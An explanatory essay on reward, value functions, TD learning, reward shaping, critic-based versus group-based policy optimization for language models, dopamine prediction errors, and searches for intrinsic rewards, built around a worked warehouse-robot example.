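# Where the evaluative signal comes from: value functions, inverse reinforcement learning and learned reward models

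## What are reward, value and feedback?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn from experience to act well. The agent may be a robot, a backgammon program or a language model, and psychologists apply the same mathematics to animals and people. At each step the agent acts and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it changes its behavior to increase its total reward.

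All of this learning depends on an evaluative signal, meaning any information about how good or bad an action or outcome was. In backgammon, the rules provide this signal by defining who wins. Most tasks people want machines to do, such as carrying a box without getting in anyone's way or writing a helpful answer, have no such rules. A designer can write a reward by hand for these tasks. If that doesn't work, engineers can try to infer a reward from what people do, or train a model on what people say about the results. Researchers in these areas often use "reward", "value" and "feedback" interchangeably, but they are different quantities, and an agent trained on one as if it were another can learn the wrong behavior even when the numbers are accurate.

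### Grades and right answers

Gureckis, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, compares evaluative feedback to a grade. A student who gets 60 percent on a test knows the work was middling but can't tell from the grade what to write next time. Instructive feedback, which Gureckis calls corrective, supplies the right answer, as when a child points at a bird and says "dog" and a caregiver says no, that's a bird. Reinforcement learning uses evaluative feedback, while supervised learning, the kind of machine learning that fits an image classifier to labeled photographs, uses instructive feedback.

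When a child mislabels a bird, the correction "That's a bird" is the same whether the child said "dog" or "cat", but a grade concerns only the work the student handed in. An agent that learns from evaluation can't know whether a decent score was the best available until it tries something else, which is why reinforcement learning needs exploration and supervised learning mostly doesn't.

Evaluative feedback is used mainly because it is easier to get, even though it carries less information than the correct action would. Gureckis points out that anyone who could name the correct action in every situation would already have solved the problem, whereas counting how many objects a robot has put away is simple. People are also often better at judging a task than at doing it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021)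 gives the example of a sports coach who could never match the athlete's performance but whose comments still help.

### A robot, a dock and a shelf

Suppose a warehouse robot starts at a dock and has to reach a shelf, where it earns a reward of +10 on arrival. Three routes lead there:

- across a wet floor, which takes two moves and costs 4 on entering the wet patch;
- down the hall, which takes three moves and costs nothing;
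- through the yard, which takes four moves and also costs nothing.

A *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the robot's location. An *action* is something it can do there. The robot has three actions at the dock, one for each route, and after that it can only carry on. A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state. It may involve chance, as in "take the hall nine times in ten". The *reward function* assigns a reward to each state, action or transition. In this warehouse it gives −4 for entering the wet patch, +10 for reaching the shelf and 0 for everything else. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal description of such a problem, consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on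 the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

The agent's aim is to collect as much as possible over the whole trip, so a single reward says little about how well it is doing. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some time t onward, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. For the robot it is 0.9, so each extra move before it reaches the shelf reduces the value of getting there by a tenth.

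| Route | Rewards in order | Return from the dock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wet floor | −4, +10 | −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 |
| Hall | 0, 0, +10 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |
| Yard | 0, 0, 0, +10 | 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 |

The hall is best, the yard a fairly close second, and the shortest route comes last.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for using a discount factor, γ. It keeps the return finite when the interaction could go on forever, and it puts more weight on rewards that come soon, which generally encourages the agent to reach its goal quickly. A discount factor of 0.9 can also be read as assuming a one-in-ten chance that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 1, the hall and the yard both return 10, so the robot has no reason to prefer the shorter walk. With γ = 0, it responds only to the very next reward, so it would avoid the puddle but have no reason to head for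 the shelf until it was one move away.

### State value, action value and advantage

The *state value* V is the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy from there:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, then follow π]

The E stands for expected value, an average over the randomness in the environment and the policy. It is easy to forget that a state's value depends on the policy. Gureckis illustrates this with a winning lottery ticket. Holding one is normally a valuable state, but not for somebody who is about to lose it.

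Value and reward can point in opposite directions at the same moment. Entering the wet patch brings the robot a reward of −4. Yet the wet patch itself has a value of 10, as high as any location in the warehouse, because the robot has already paid the cost and the shelf is one move away. (The first location in the hall is worth only 9.)

The *action value* Q is the return an agent can expect if it takes a particular action first and follows the policy afterward:

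Q(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π] = E[r + γV(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the state the agent lands in. For the wet floor this gives −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5, the same figure as before. Since the robot has no further choices once it leaves the dock, the three action values there are simply the returns of the three routes. In a bigger building, with junctions along the way, they too would depend on the policy.

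The *advantage* A is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Zhang and colleagues describe advantage as the gain from an action relative to the average action taken in that state. The average depends on the robot's policy, so the same move can have a positive advantage for one robot and a negative advantage for another. At the dock, the value is about 6.80 for a robot that picks among the three routes at random, 5 for one that always crosses the wet floor, and 8.1 for one that always takes the hall.

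| First move | Reward | Q | A, random robot | A, wet-floor robot | A, hall robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wet floor | −4 | 5 | −1.80 | 0 | −3.10 |
| Hall | 0 | 8.1 | +1.30 | +3.10 | 0 |
| Yard | 0 | 7.29 | +0.49 | +2.29 | −0.81 |

The yard is a big improvement for a robot that usually goes through the puddle, but worse for one that already takes the hall, even though the yard itself is the same in both columns. Once the robot always takes the best action, that action's advantage is exactly zero.

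An agent normally doesn't know these numbers at first and has to estimate them. One method is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate toward the next reward plus the estimate for the next step. In describing actor-critic algorithms, Murphy uses "actor" for the policy and "critic" for the learned value or advantage function that helps improve it.

### Four things that people confuse

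The first is the reward the agent actually received, such as the −4 the robot got when it entered the puddle on its trip.

A reward model is a learned prediction of that reward. Suppose nobody can install a puddle sensor, so engineers train a function on past examples to predict the reward from camera images. It might output −3.5 for the wet patch and sometimes, wrongly, for a shiny dry floor. If the robot trains on these predictions, they serve as its reward, errors included.

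A value function is a learned prediction of *return*, meaning all the reward still to come. For the step into the puddle, an accurate value function gives 5 because it also includes the reward from the shelf.

With language models, reward models and value functions are easy to confuse because both may use the same kind of network and take the same text as input. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training such models, distinguishes them by what they estimate. A reward model estimates how good a whole answer is, and a value function estimates how much reward remains from a given point. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) measured how much the two can differ. Given two complete answers to the same prompt, seven ordinary reward models picked the one marked as better in the preference data 84 to 94 percent of the time. Given only the first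 half of each answer, they picked it 48 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Their training had used only the score at the end of each answer, so their scores in the middle were close to noise.

Nikulkov then added two terms to the training objective, which pull the score at each point toward the next score and toward the final one. In the largest model, accuracy on half-answers rose to 88.9 percent and accuracy on complete answers did not change. On a list of Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, this kind of model's score fell sharply at the 10 and partly recovered over the later, correct numbers. The reward model had in effect become an approximate value function, which estimates the final reward given the text so far. Its half-way scores still had errors that a true expected value would not have. Its scores also came to depend on the policy, as a value function's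 do, because the expected reward for half an answer depends on which policy writes the rest.

The fourth thing is a person's feedback, and it is the hardest to place. A supervisor watches the robot turn into the yard and presses a green button. What does the press measure? Researchers have built working systems on at least three readings, which Zhang and colleagues set side by side:

- *Reward.* The press rates the move itself, and the robot should accumulate presses as it would any other reward. Pilarski and colleagues did this in 2011 with presses worth +0.5 or −0.5. Their agent learned useful policies when the trainer was consistent and worse ones when the trainer was not.
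- *Action value.* The press rates the move together with where it leads. TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, assumes that the trainer has a desired policy in mind and that the feedback is roughly the Q of the move under that policy. The agent learns to predict the feedback and takes whichever action has the highest prediction.
- *Advantage.* The press says that the move was better than what the robot usually does. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, puts the feedback where the advantage would go in an actor-critic algorithm.

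Interpreting human feedback as a reward is the most obvious approach and probably the least faithful to how people judge. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on teaching robot arms, notes that a human teacher's rating already takes an action's long-term consequences into account, because the teacher knows the task. A reward is supposed to leave those consequences out so that the algorithm can add them up itself. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central theoretical contribution of this line of research is the recognition that human feedback is not an MDP reward.

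The warehouse example shows what goes wrong when a robot treats action values as rewards. Suppose the supervisor rates every move with its exact action value. The ratings are 8.1, 9 and 10 along the hall, and 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 through the yard. If the robot maximizes the discounted sum of these ratings, the hall comes to 8.1 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 10 = 24.3 and the yard to 29.16. The robot goes through the yard because the longer walk collects one more favorable rating. A robot that just took the highest-rated move at the dock, as TAMER would, would go down the hall.

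This doesn't settle which reading is right in general, and there may be no general answer. *APPLE* (2021), a paper on robot navigation, describes most methods in the area as attempts to fit the human signal into the classical framework, as an advantage, a value or a reward. Zhang and colleagues add that the nature of the feedback may vary with the task and the trainer. They also report that in simulations by MacGlashan's group, an algorithm's convergence depended critically on whether the feedback was the kind it assumed.

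Asking people to compare two stretches of behavior, instead of rating one, leaves a similar ambiguity. If one clip shows the robot's first move into the hall and another shows its first move into the yard, both contain a reward of 0, so summed reward gives no reason to prefer either. A supervisor who knows the building would pick the hall. *Regret*, the shortfall from the best the agent could have done, is 0 for the first clip and 0.81 for the second. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that differences in regret predicted people's choices better than differences in summed reward.

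### Rewards, behavior or judgments

Value estimation starts from rewards. In the warehouse, it takes a log of trips with the −4s and +10s filled in and produces a set of estimates, such as 8.1 for the hall. It takes the reward function as given, so it cannot determine whether 4 is the right penalty for a wet floor.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior. The data might be a log of a warehouse worker pushing a cart from the dock to the shelf through the hall, day after day, with no rewards recorded. IRL looks for a reward function that would make this behavior sensible, perhaps one that penalizes puddles and delay.

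In reward modeling, a supervisor watches recordings of two trips and says which was better, or gives each a score. Training on these judgments produces a function that predicts scores for trips the supervisor has never seen.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes IRL and reward modeling as addressing the same high-level problem, with implementations so different that people often treat them as separate fields. Some work brings them back together. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models demonstrations, comparisons and corrections as choices, and assumes that a person is more likely to make a choice the more reward it carries. All three then serve as evidence about one hidden reward function. Both IRL and reward modeling produce only rewards, such as a penalty for the puddle and a positive reward for the shelf.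 A robot at the dock that has only these rewards still has to work out, by estimating values or by some other method, that it should take the hall.

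## How does a value function learn its estimates?

A value function estimates rewards that haven't arrived yet. It can learn to do this because each return contains the next one. Taking γ out of every term after the first gives

Gₜ = rₜ + γ(rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + …) = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

so the return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on. Averaging both sides over the randomness in the environment and the policy gives the *Bellman equation*:

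V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

On the hall route, the warehouse robot passes two locations, the hall and the corner, between the dock and the shelf. For a robot that always takes this route, the corner is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, since the trip ends at the shelf. The hall is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the dock is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. For a robot that picks its route at random, the same equation averages over the three first moves and gives the 6.80 from the previous section.

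A second version of the equation describes the best possible policy by taking the maximum over actions instead of the average. Murphy notes that the optimal values are its only solution. An engineer with a complete map of the warehouse and its rewards can therefore start from any guesses and repeatedly apply the right-hand side to every location. When γ is 0.9, each sweep cuts the largest error by at least a tenth. A robot usually has no such map and has to learn from its own trips.

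### Learning from trips

The simplest method is to wait until a trip ends, work out the return from each location on the way, and average over many trips. This is Monte Carlo estimation. After each trip it moves every estimate part of the way toward the return that followed:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[G − V(s)]

where η, the learning rate, sets how far. Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for G. It uses the Bellman equation to put the next reward and the next estimate in its place:

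V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the *TD error*. It is positive when a step turned out better than the old estimate implied, and negative when it turned out worse.

Suppose the robot starts with all its estimates at zero and walks the hall route with a learning rate of 0.5, updating each location's estimate as it leaves that location.

| After run | Dock | Hall | Corner |
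| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Limit | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

With each run, the reward at the shelf affects the estimate for one more location back along the route. On the first run, no estimate changes until the last move, which brings a reward of 10 where the robot expected 0. The corner's estimate rises by half of the difference, to 5. On the second run, the hall's estimate moves halfway from 0 to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, reaching 2.25. The dock's estimate first changes on the third run, when it rises to half of 0.9 × 2.25, or about 1.01.

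Monte Carlo estimation would have been faster here. With the same learning rate, the dock's estimated value would be 4.05 after one run and 7.09 after three. But every trip in this example is identical. When steps involve chance, a complete return combines the randomness of all of them, and Murphy gives the resulting high variance as the main reason to prefer TD. Monte Carlo estimation also can't update its estimates until the trip is over, so it can't be used for tasks that never end.

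Suppose a pallet blocks the shelf on one trip in ten, and the robot gets no reward on those trips. After hundreds of trips, its estimate for the corner has settled near 9. A new doorway is then opened that leads straight to the corner, and the pallet is blocking the shelf on the robot's first trip through it. Monte Carlo estimation moves the doorway's value toward 0, while TD moves it toward 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 because it uses the estimate for the corner that the robot learned on earlier trips.

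The two methods are the ends of a scale. Between them, an agent can add up the real rewards for several steps, such as two or ten, and then use an estimate for the rest. TD(λ) takes a weighted average of the results for every number of steps. It is the one-step update above when λ = 0 and Monte Carlo estimation when λ = 1.

### Bootstrapping creates no evaluation

Updating an estimate toward a target that contains another estimate is called *bootstrapping*. The reward r is the only part of the target that comes from outside the value function, and without it the update would be circular.

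If every reward in the warehouse is zero, the Bellman equation reduces to V(s) = 0.9 × E[V(s′)]. The largest absolute value can then be at most 0.9 times itself, so every value must be zero. A robot that starts with estimates of zero never changes them, because every TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. If it starts with estimates of 5 for all three locations, they become 4.75, 4.75 and 2.5 after one run and move toward zero with further runs.

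Bootstrapping passes evaluation backward from the states where rewards arrive and adds none of its own. It also passes back any mistakes in those rewards. If the designer had typed −0.4 for the wet floor instead of −4, the wet route would be worth −0.4 + 9 = 8.6, and a robot following a perfectly trained value function would go through the puddle.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) compares a learned value function to the secondary rewards of animal psychology, which are events that become rewarding because they predict a primary reward, one that evolution has built in. Primary rewards are intermittent, and the learned value function adds a running evaluation between them that is consistent with them.

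But it is consistent only if the estimates converge. With a separate table entry for each state, TD converges to the correct values under suitable conditions. With a neural network, as Murphy explains, it can diverge because each update to the network also changes the target.

### Using values as rewards

A robot that gets a reward only at the shelf may wander for a long time before it receives any reward to learn from. Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called *reward shaping*, but this can backfire. In Murphy's example, a soccer agent earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

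Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of bonus avoids this. Give each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and for every move from s to s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The theorem states that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential. The reason is that the bonuses cancel along the way. Over a trip from s₀ to s₁, s₂ and so on, they add up to

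[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

provided the potential is zero where the trip ends. Every route from the dock gains or loses the same amount, so their order stays the same. The soccer agent would get its bonus for reaching the ball and pay it back on stepping away. According to the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, the theorem also holds in the other direction: among rewards that a designer might add, only this form is safe in every possible environment.

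The most informative potential is the optimal value function itself. At the dock, where V is 8.1, it gives:

| First move | r | γV(s′) | Shaped reward, r + γV(s′) − V(dock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wet floor | −4 | 9 | −3.1 |
| Hall | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Yard | 0 | 7.29 | −0.81 |

These are the advantages of the three moves for a robot that always takes the hall. The formula in the last column is also the TD error. Once the value estimates are right, the average TD error after an action equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the action's advantage.

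With these shaped rewards, even a short-sighted robot, with γ = 0, would walk down the hall. But the designer would have to know V beforehand, which would leave the robot little to learn. A rough guess at V still helps. Wiewiora (2011) proved that potential-based shaping produces exactly the same updates as adding the potential to the agent's initial Q-values. The shaping gives the agent a head start, while the original reward still determines the goal.

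### The critic and the group average

Actor-critic training also uses the TD error to improve a policy. The actor takes an action, the critic supplies V for the states before and after it, and the resulting TD error estimates the action's advantage. The algorithm then makes the action more likely if the estimate is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also adjusts the critic toward the rewards received.

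An actor can learn without a critic if it weights each action by the return that followed. Suppose a robot that picks routes at random crosses the wet floor and gets a return of 5. Since 5 is positive, the update makes the wet floor more likely. Learning still works on average, because the hall's probability rises by more each time the robot tries it, but the robot needs many trips to learn to prefer the hall. Subtracting the critic's estimate of 6.80 from the return gives −1.80, so the update now makes the wet floor less likely. The subtraction makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

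Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm from 2017, was the standard way to train language models on human feedback. Each token, a word or piece of a word, is an action, and the state is the text so far. The reward typically arrives once, at the end of the answer. PPO clips its objective so that changing a token's probability too far in a single update brings no further improvement in the objective. It estimates advantages by mixing TD errors over different spans, using the λ of TD(λ).

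The critic uses a lot of memory. It is often as large as the language model, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), and *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) lists four models that PPO typically keeps in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the original policy. The critic's estimates can also be poor. *OPPO* (2026) cites a finding from the VinePPO project that PPO's critic barely outperformed a random baseline on long reasoning problems.

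Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath project, drops the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

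The group mean is still a Monte Carlo estimate of V for the prompt, computed afresh each time and then discarded. It doesn't estimate the value of the states in between, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including those in correct steps before a mistake. *Le Critique* (2026) also notes that training has to wait for the slowest answer in each group.

### Do learned critics help?

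After DeepSeek used GRPO for its R1 reasoning model, most open-source developers stopped using critics. In 2026 several groups returned to them, and their results suggest that a carefully trained critic is worth having when data is scarce.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same training objective but estimated advantages differently. Which method did better depended mostly on batch size, the number of attempts that go into each update. On math problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, while GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and above. With agents doing long command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

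The critic helped more in longer tasks. In 5-step episodes of Pendulum, a simple simulated control task, GRPO needed a batch size of 4 to overtake the version of PPO that bootstraps most. It needed 256 in 25-step episodes and 65,536 in 200-step episodes.

Wei and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between noise and bias. Random noise in GRPO's estimates averages out as batches grow, but a critic's errors don't, because they push every estimate the same way. To check, they used about two million attempts to estimate the true direction of improvement in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. PPO's updates were less noisy than GRPO's in 66 of 90 comparisons, but their average was always farther from the true direction.

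Whether a critic saves computing depends on the batch size. For the command-line agents, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With a batch of 2,048, GRPO got the same scores as PPO with 18 to 29 percent less computing. These critics were helped by information the policy could not see: the reference answer and a worked solution in the math runs, and the grading tests in the others. The command-line results also come from only one training run per setting.

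In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) studied why critics fail. They trained a small model on 1,460 math problems it could already solve, so any failure to reach a near-perfect score had to come from the training method. One problem was bootstrapping, which means including the critic's own earlier predictions in its training target. The critic's predictions soon accounted for almost all the variation in the target, which is normally a sign of accuracy, but training stayed unstable because the critic was mostly predicting its own output. Training the critic on the actual final reward made learning steadier.

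They also limited the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards and stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size. Advantages should shrink toward zero as a policy approaches its best, and rescaling amplifies the remaining noise. On about 40,000 math problems, the repaired critic did better with one answer per prompt than a group method with 16, for the same total number of answers. I think this is the strongest evidence that critics were weak partly because of poor training recipes.

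In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) went further and used a critic as the reward. They trained a critic alongside a math model, froze it, and continued training the model with the critic's predictions in place of checked answers. The model did about as well as one that still had the checked answers. The critic had itself learned to evaluate from about 560,000 answers that a program had marked right or wrong. It had also learned a bias against length, scoring longer answers lower than equally correct shorter answers to the same problem. A model that trained on the raw scores stopped reasoning. To prevent this, Li and colleagues used another 512 checked answers to correct the scores for length and round them to 0 or 1.

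### Dopamine and the TD error

The activity of some dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain behaves much like a TD error. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* reviews experiments in which animals see a pattern on a screen and then get a drop of juice. At first the neurons fire strongly when the juice arrives. With training, the response moves to the earliest cue that predicts the juice.

The warehouse example shows why a TD error would do this. Once the robot has learned that the corner is worth 10, reaching the shelf produces an error of 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. An unexpected start signal raises the expected return from around zero to 8.1, so it produces a large positive error. If the shelf is empty, the error is −10. Dopamine neurons likewise pause when an outcome is worse than expected.

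Dopamine responses also match the TD error in size. In *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, cues predicted a large reward of 0.4 ml or a small one of 0.1 ml with different probabilities. The neurons responded more to the large reward when the cue had made it seem unlikely, and dipped further at the small one when the cue had made the large one seem likely. These differences became statistically significant after 9 and 16 trials. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multi-step task in which monkey neurons' responses closely followed the TD error computed from the sum of future rewards.

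There is also causal evidence. Researchers can genetically modify dopamine neurons so that light makes them fire. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that mice learned to press a lever for this stimulation, and that some kept pressing when it came with a foot shock.

Two findings don't fit the simplest TD model. In that model, the response to the cue should grow as the response to the reward shrinks. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, the reward response in mice fell within a single session, but the cue response took weeks of training to grow. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, 14 rats first learned that cue A led to cue B, with no reward, and then that B led to food. When A came on again, the rats went to the food cup more often than they did for a control cue. One-step TD would give A no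 value, since B had no value when the rats saw the two together. The rats had inferred A's value from the two pairings, and according to the study, their dopamine signals reflected such inferred values as well as those learned directly.

### Values that depend on the alternatives

People who learn by trial and error often store how an outcome compared with the alternatives instead of how much it was worth. Experimenters detect this by teaching people about options in fixed pairs and then pairing the options differently.

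Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri ran an experiment with 800 people in 2021, and Molinaro and Collins reanalyzed the data in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023). Participants first made 120 choices between symbols in four pairs. In each pair, one symbol paid out 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. The payout was 10 points in two of the pairs and 1 point in the other two. Participants then made another 120 choices between symbols from different pairs. In one of these new pairs, the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, faced the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. People chose the more valuable symbol only 42 percent of the time, less often than chance.

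A robot that stored only advantages couldn't tell which dock to start from either, because the best route from every dock has an advantage of 0, whether it leads to a reward of 10 or 1.

One explanation is *range adaptation*, in which people rescale each outcome by the best and worst available:

(r − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Range adaptation turns 10 points in one pair and 1 point in the other into the same score of 1. Molinaro and Collins propose instead that people mix the points they get with an internal reward for picking the best option on offer. To separate the two accounts, they taught 50 people about two sets of three symbols, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. People sometimes chose among all three symbols in a set, but they often chose between just the middle and worst symbols in the first set, or the middle and best in the second. Range adaptation predicts no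 preference between the two middle symbols, because they were worth the same and came from sets with the same range. But when choosing between them, people picked the one from the first set, which had usually been the best option on offer, 76 percent of the time. They also rated it at 56 points, against 39 for the other.

The result held up in a second sample of 55 people and in a control experiment that kept the unavailable symbol and its outcome on the screen to make people less likely to treat each pair as a separate set. The older data are less clear-cut, and in one dataset of 60 people range adaptation fit slightly better.

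LNC2, the laboratory behind the 2021 experiment, argues that relative values are useful because reducing outcomes to "win" or "lose" helps people decide better and faster in the task at hand, and people can't know what the next task will be. This simplification may also explain why good learning conditions can make later choices worse. In Molinaro and Collins's analysis, people relied more on the internal reward when they could see how many points the unchosen symbol would have given, and when the pairs came in separate blocks. Both conditions make it easier to see which symbol wins, and the number of points matters less.

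## Who decides what is rewarded?

The people in those experiments earned points for the symbols they chose. Nobody paid them for choosing the best symbol on offer, yet many seem to have found that rewarding in itself. The standard diagram of reinforcement learning has no obvious place for such a reward. It shows two boxes, an agent and an environment. The agent sends out actions and gets back states and rewards, and the critic that computes the rewards is part of the environment. (This critic applies the reward function. It is not the learned critic of an actor-critic algorithm.)

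The convention is a little odd even for the warehouse robot, because the −4 for a puddle comes from a sensor and a line of code, and both may be on board the robot.

Singh and colleagues consider the diagram seriously misleading for animals, and they redraw it with the environment split in two. The external environment is the outside world. The internal environment is everything in the animal except the learning agent, including its muscles, its dopamine system and the critic, which produces the rewards. The agent makes decisions, and the internal environment turns them into movements. When the animal finds food, the reward is the critic's response rather than the food itself, and its size depends on how hungry the animal is.

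None of this changes the mathematics. But if the critic is part of the organism, something must have built it, and for animals that was evolution.

### Searching for a good reward

Singh and colleagues treat the reward function as the result of a search. The search needs a learning agent, a set of reward functions it could have, a range of environments it could find itself in, and a *fitness function* F that scores a whole lifetime, for example by counting meals. The *optimal reward function* is the one that produces the highest average fitness:

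r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

where h is the history of the agent's life as it learns from r in a randomly drawn environment. The agent itself never sees F. It learns from r, and the search applies F to the finished life.

One candidate for r is fitness itself, given to the agent as fitness accumulates. If the search includes this candidate, the optimal reward can't do worse. The experiments tested whether any other reward does better.

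In the "hungry-thirsty" experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6×6 grid divided into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water, and the corners changed from life to life. Eating kept the agent from being hungry for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The search tried 3,240 reward functions, which gave different values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one did best:

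| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It contains a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-only reward penalized thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04.

The penalty for thirst probably had to be this small to keep drinking from outweighing eating. A drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps, so at 0.04 a step it is worth roughly 0.4, a little less than the 0.5 for a meal. With a penalty of 0.4 a step, a drink would be worth about eight meals. Some of the reward functions penalized thirst so heavily that agents didn't eat often enough.

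Rewarding fitness alone did worse because each agent has only one lifetime to learn. With unlimited time, an agent rewarded only for eating could learn that water is valuable, because value spreads back from the meal to the drink that made it possible. The search can build the value of water into the reward, since water helps in every environment, but each agent still has to learn where the water is because its location varies.

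Exploration also played a part. The simplest fitness-only reward, which was positive for eating and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The agent's initial value estimates were close to zero, so a negative reward for each hungry step would soon make the actions it had tried look worse than the ones it hadn't, leading it to try new ones. A reward of zero doesn't have this effect, which Singh and colleagues suggest is the likely reason for the poor result.

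### Curiosity as a built-in reward

In 1950 Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without outside reward. Psychologists call this *intrinsic motivation*, doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review similar findings, including rats that crossed electrified grids to explore new places.

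Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity is a primary reward, which evolution built in because it helped animals reproduce. Two facts suggest that exploring is not just a secondary reward, learned because it led to food in the past. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the connection. Also, a cue that stops predicting food gradually loses its appeal, whereas exploration stays appealing.

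Their searches produced something similar. In one experiment, food was kept in closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. The boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger less while a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, and they already knew how to get food when it appeared.

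The largest difference came in a foraging task with three corridors. A worm was hidden at the end of one corridor, and whenever the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. Over 10,000 steps, an agent with a fitness-only reward ate an average of 1.1 worms, an agent that moved at random ate 60.5, and an agent with the best reward ate 408.7. That reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking actions the agent hadn't taken recently.

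The agent planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it expected worms where it had found them before and got stuck. A longer life would not have fixed this. Potential-based shaping would not have fixed it permanently either, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the agent was stuck because it followed the policy that looked optimal to it.

Singh and colleagues see no sharp distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Sex is more directly connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it.

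Engineers also write curiosity rewards by hand. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one computed only from what the agent observes during its life, and notes that the existing kinds have characteristic failures. In the best-known failure, an agent rewarded for seeing things it failed to predict can get endless reward by changing the channel on a television. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, recounts an experiment by Burda and others in which such a television drastically slowed learning, though some agents still eventually did the task.

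Later searches for rewards have had mixed results. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, evolved mixtures of rewards for agency, novelty and reactivity that shifted during training. The best mixture improved on the task reward alone by about 11 percent on a simple key-and-door puzzle, but most of the evolved schedules were less reliable on a harder puzzle.

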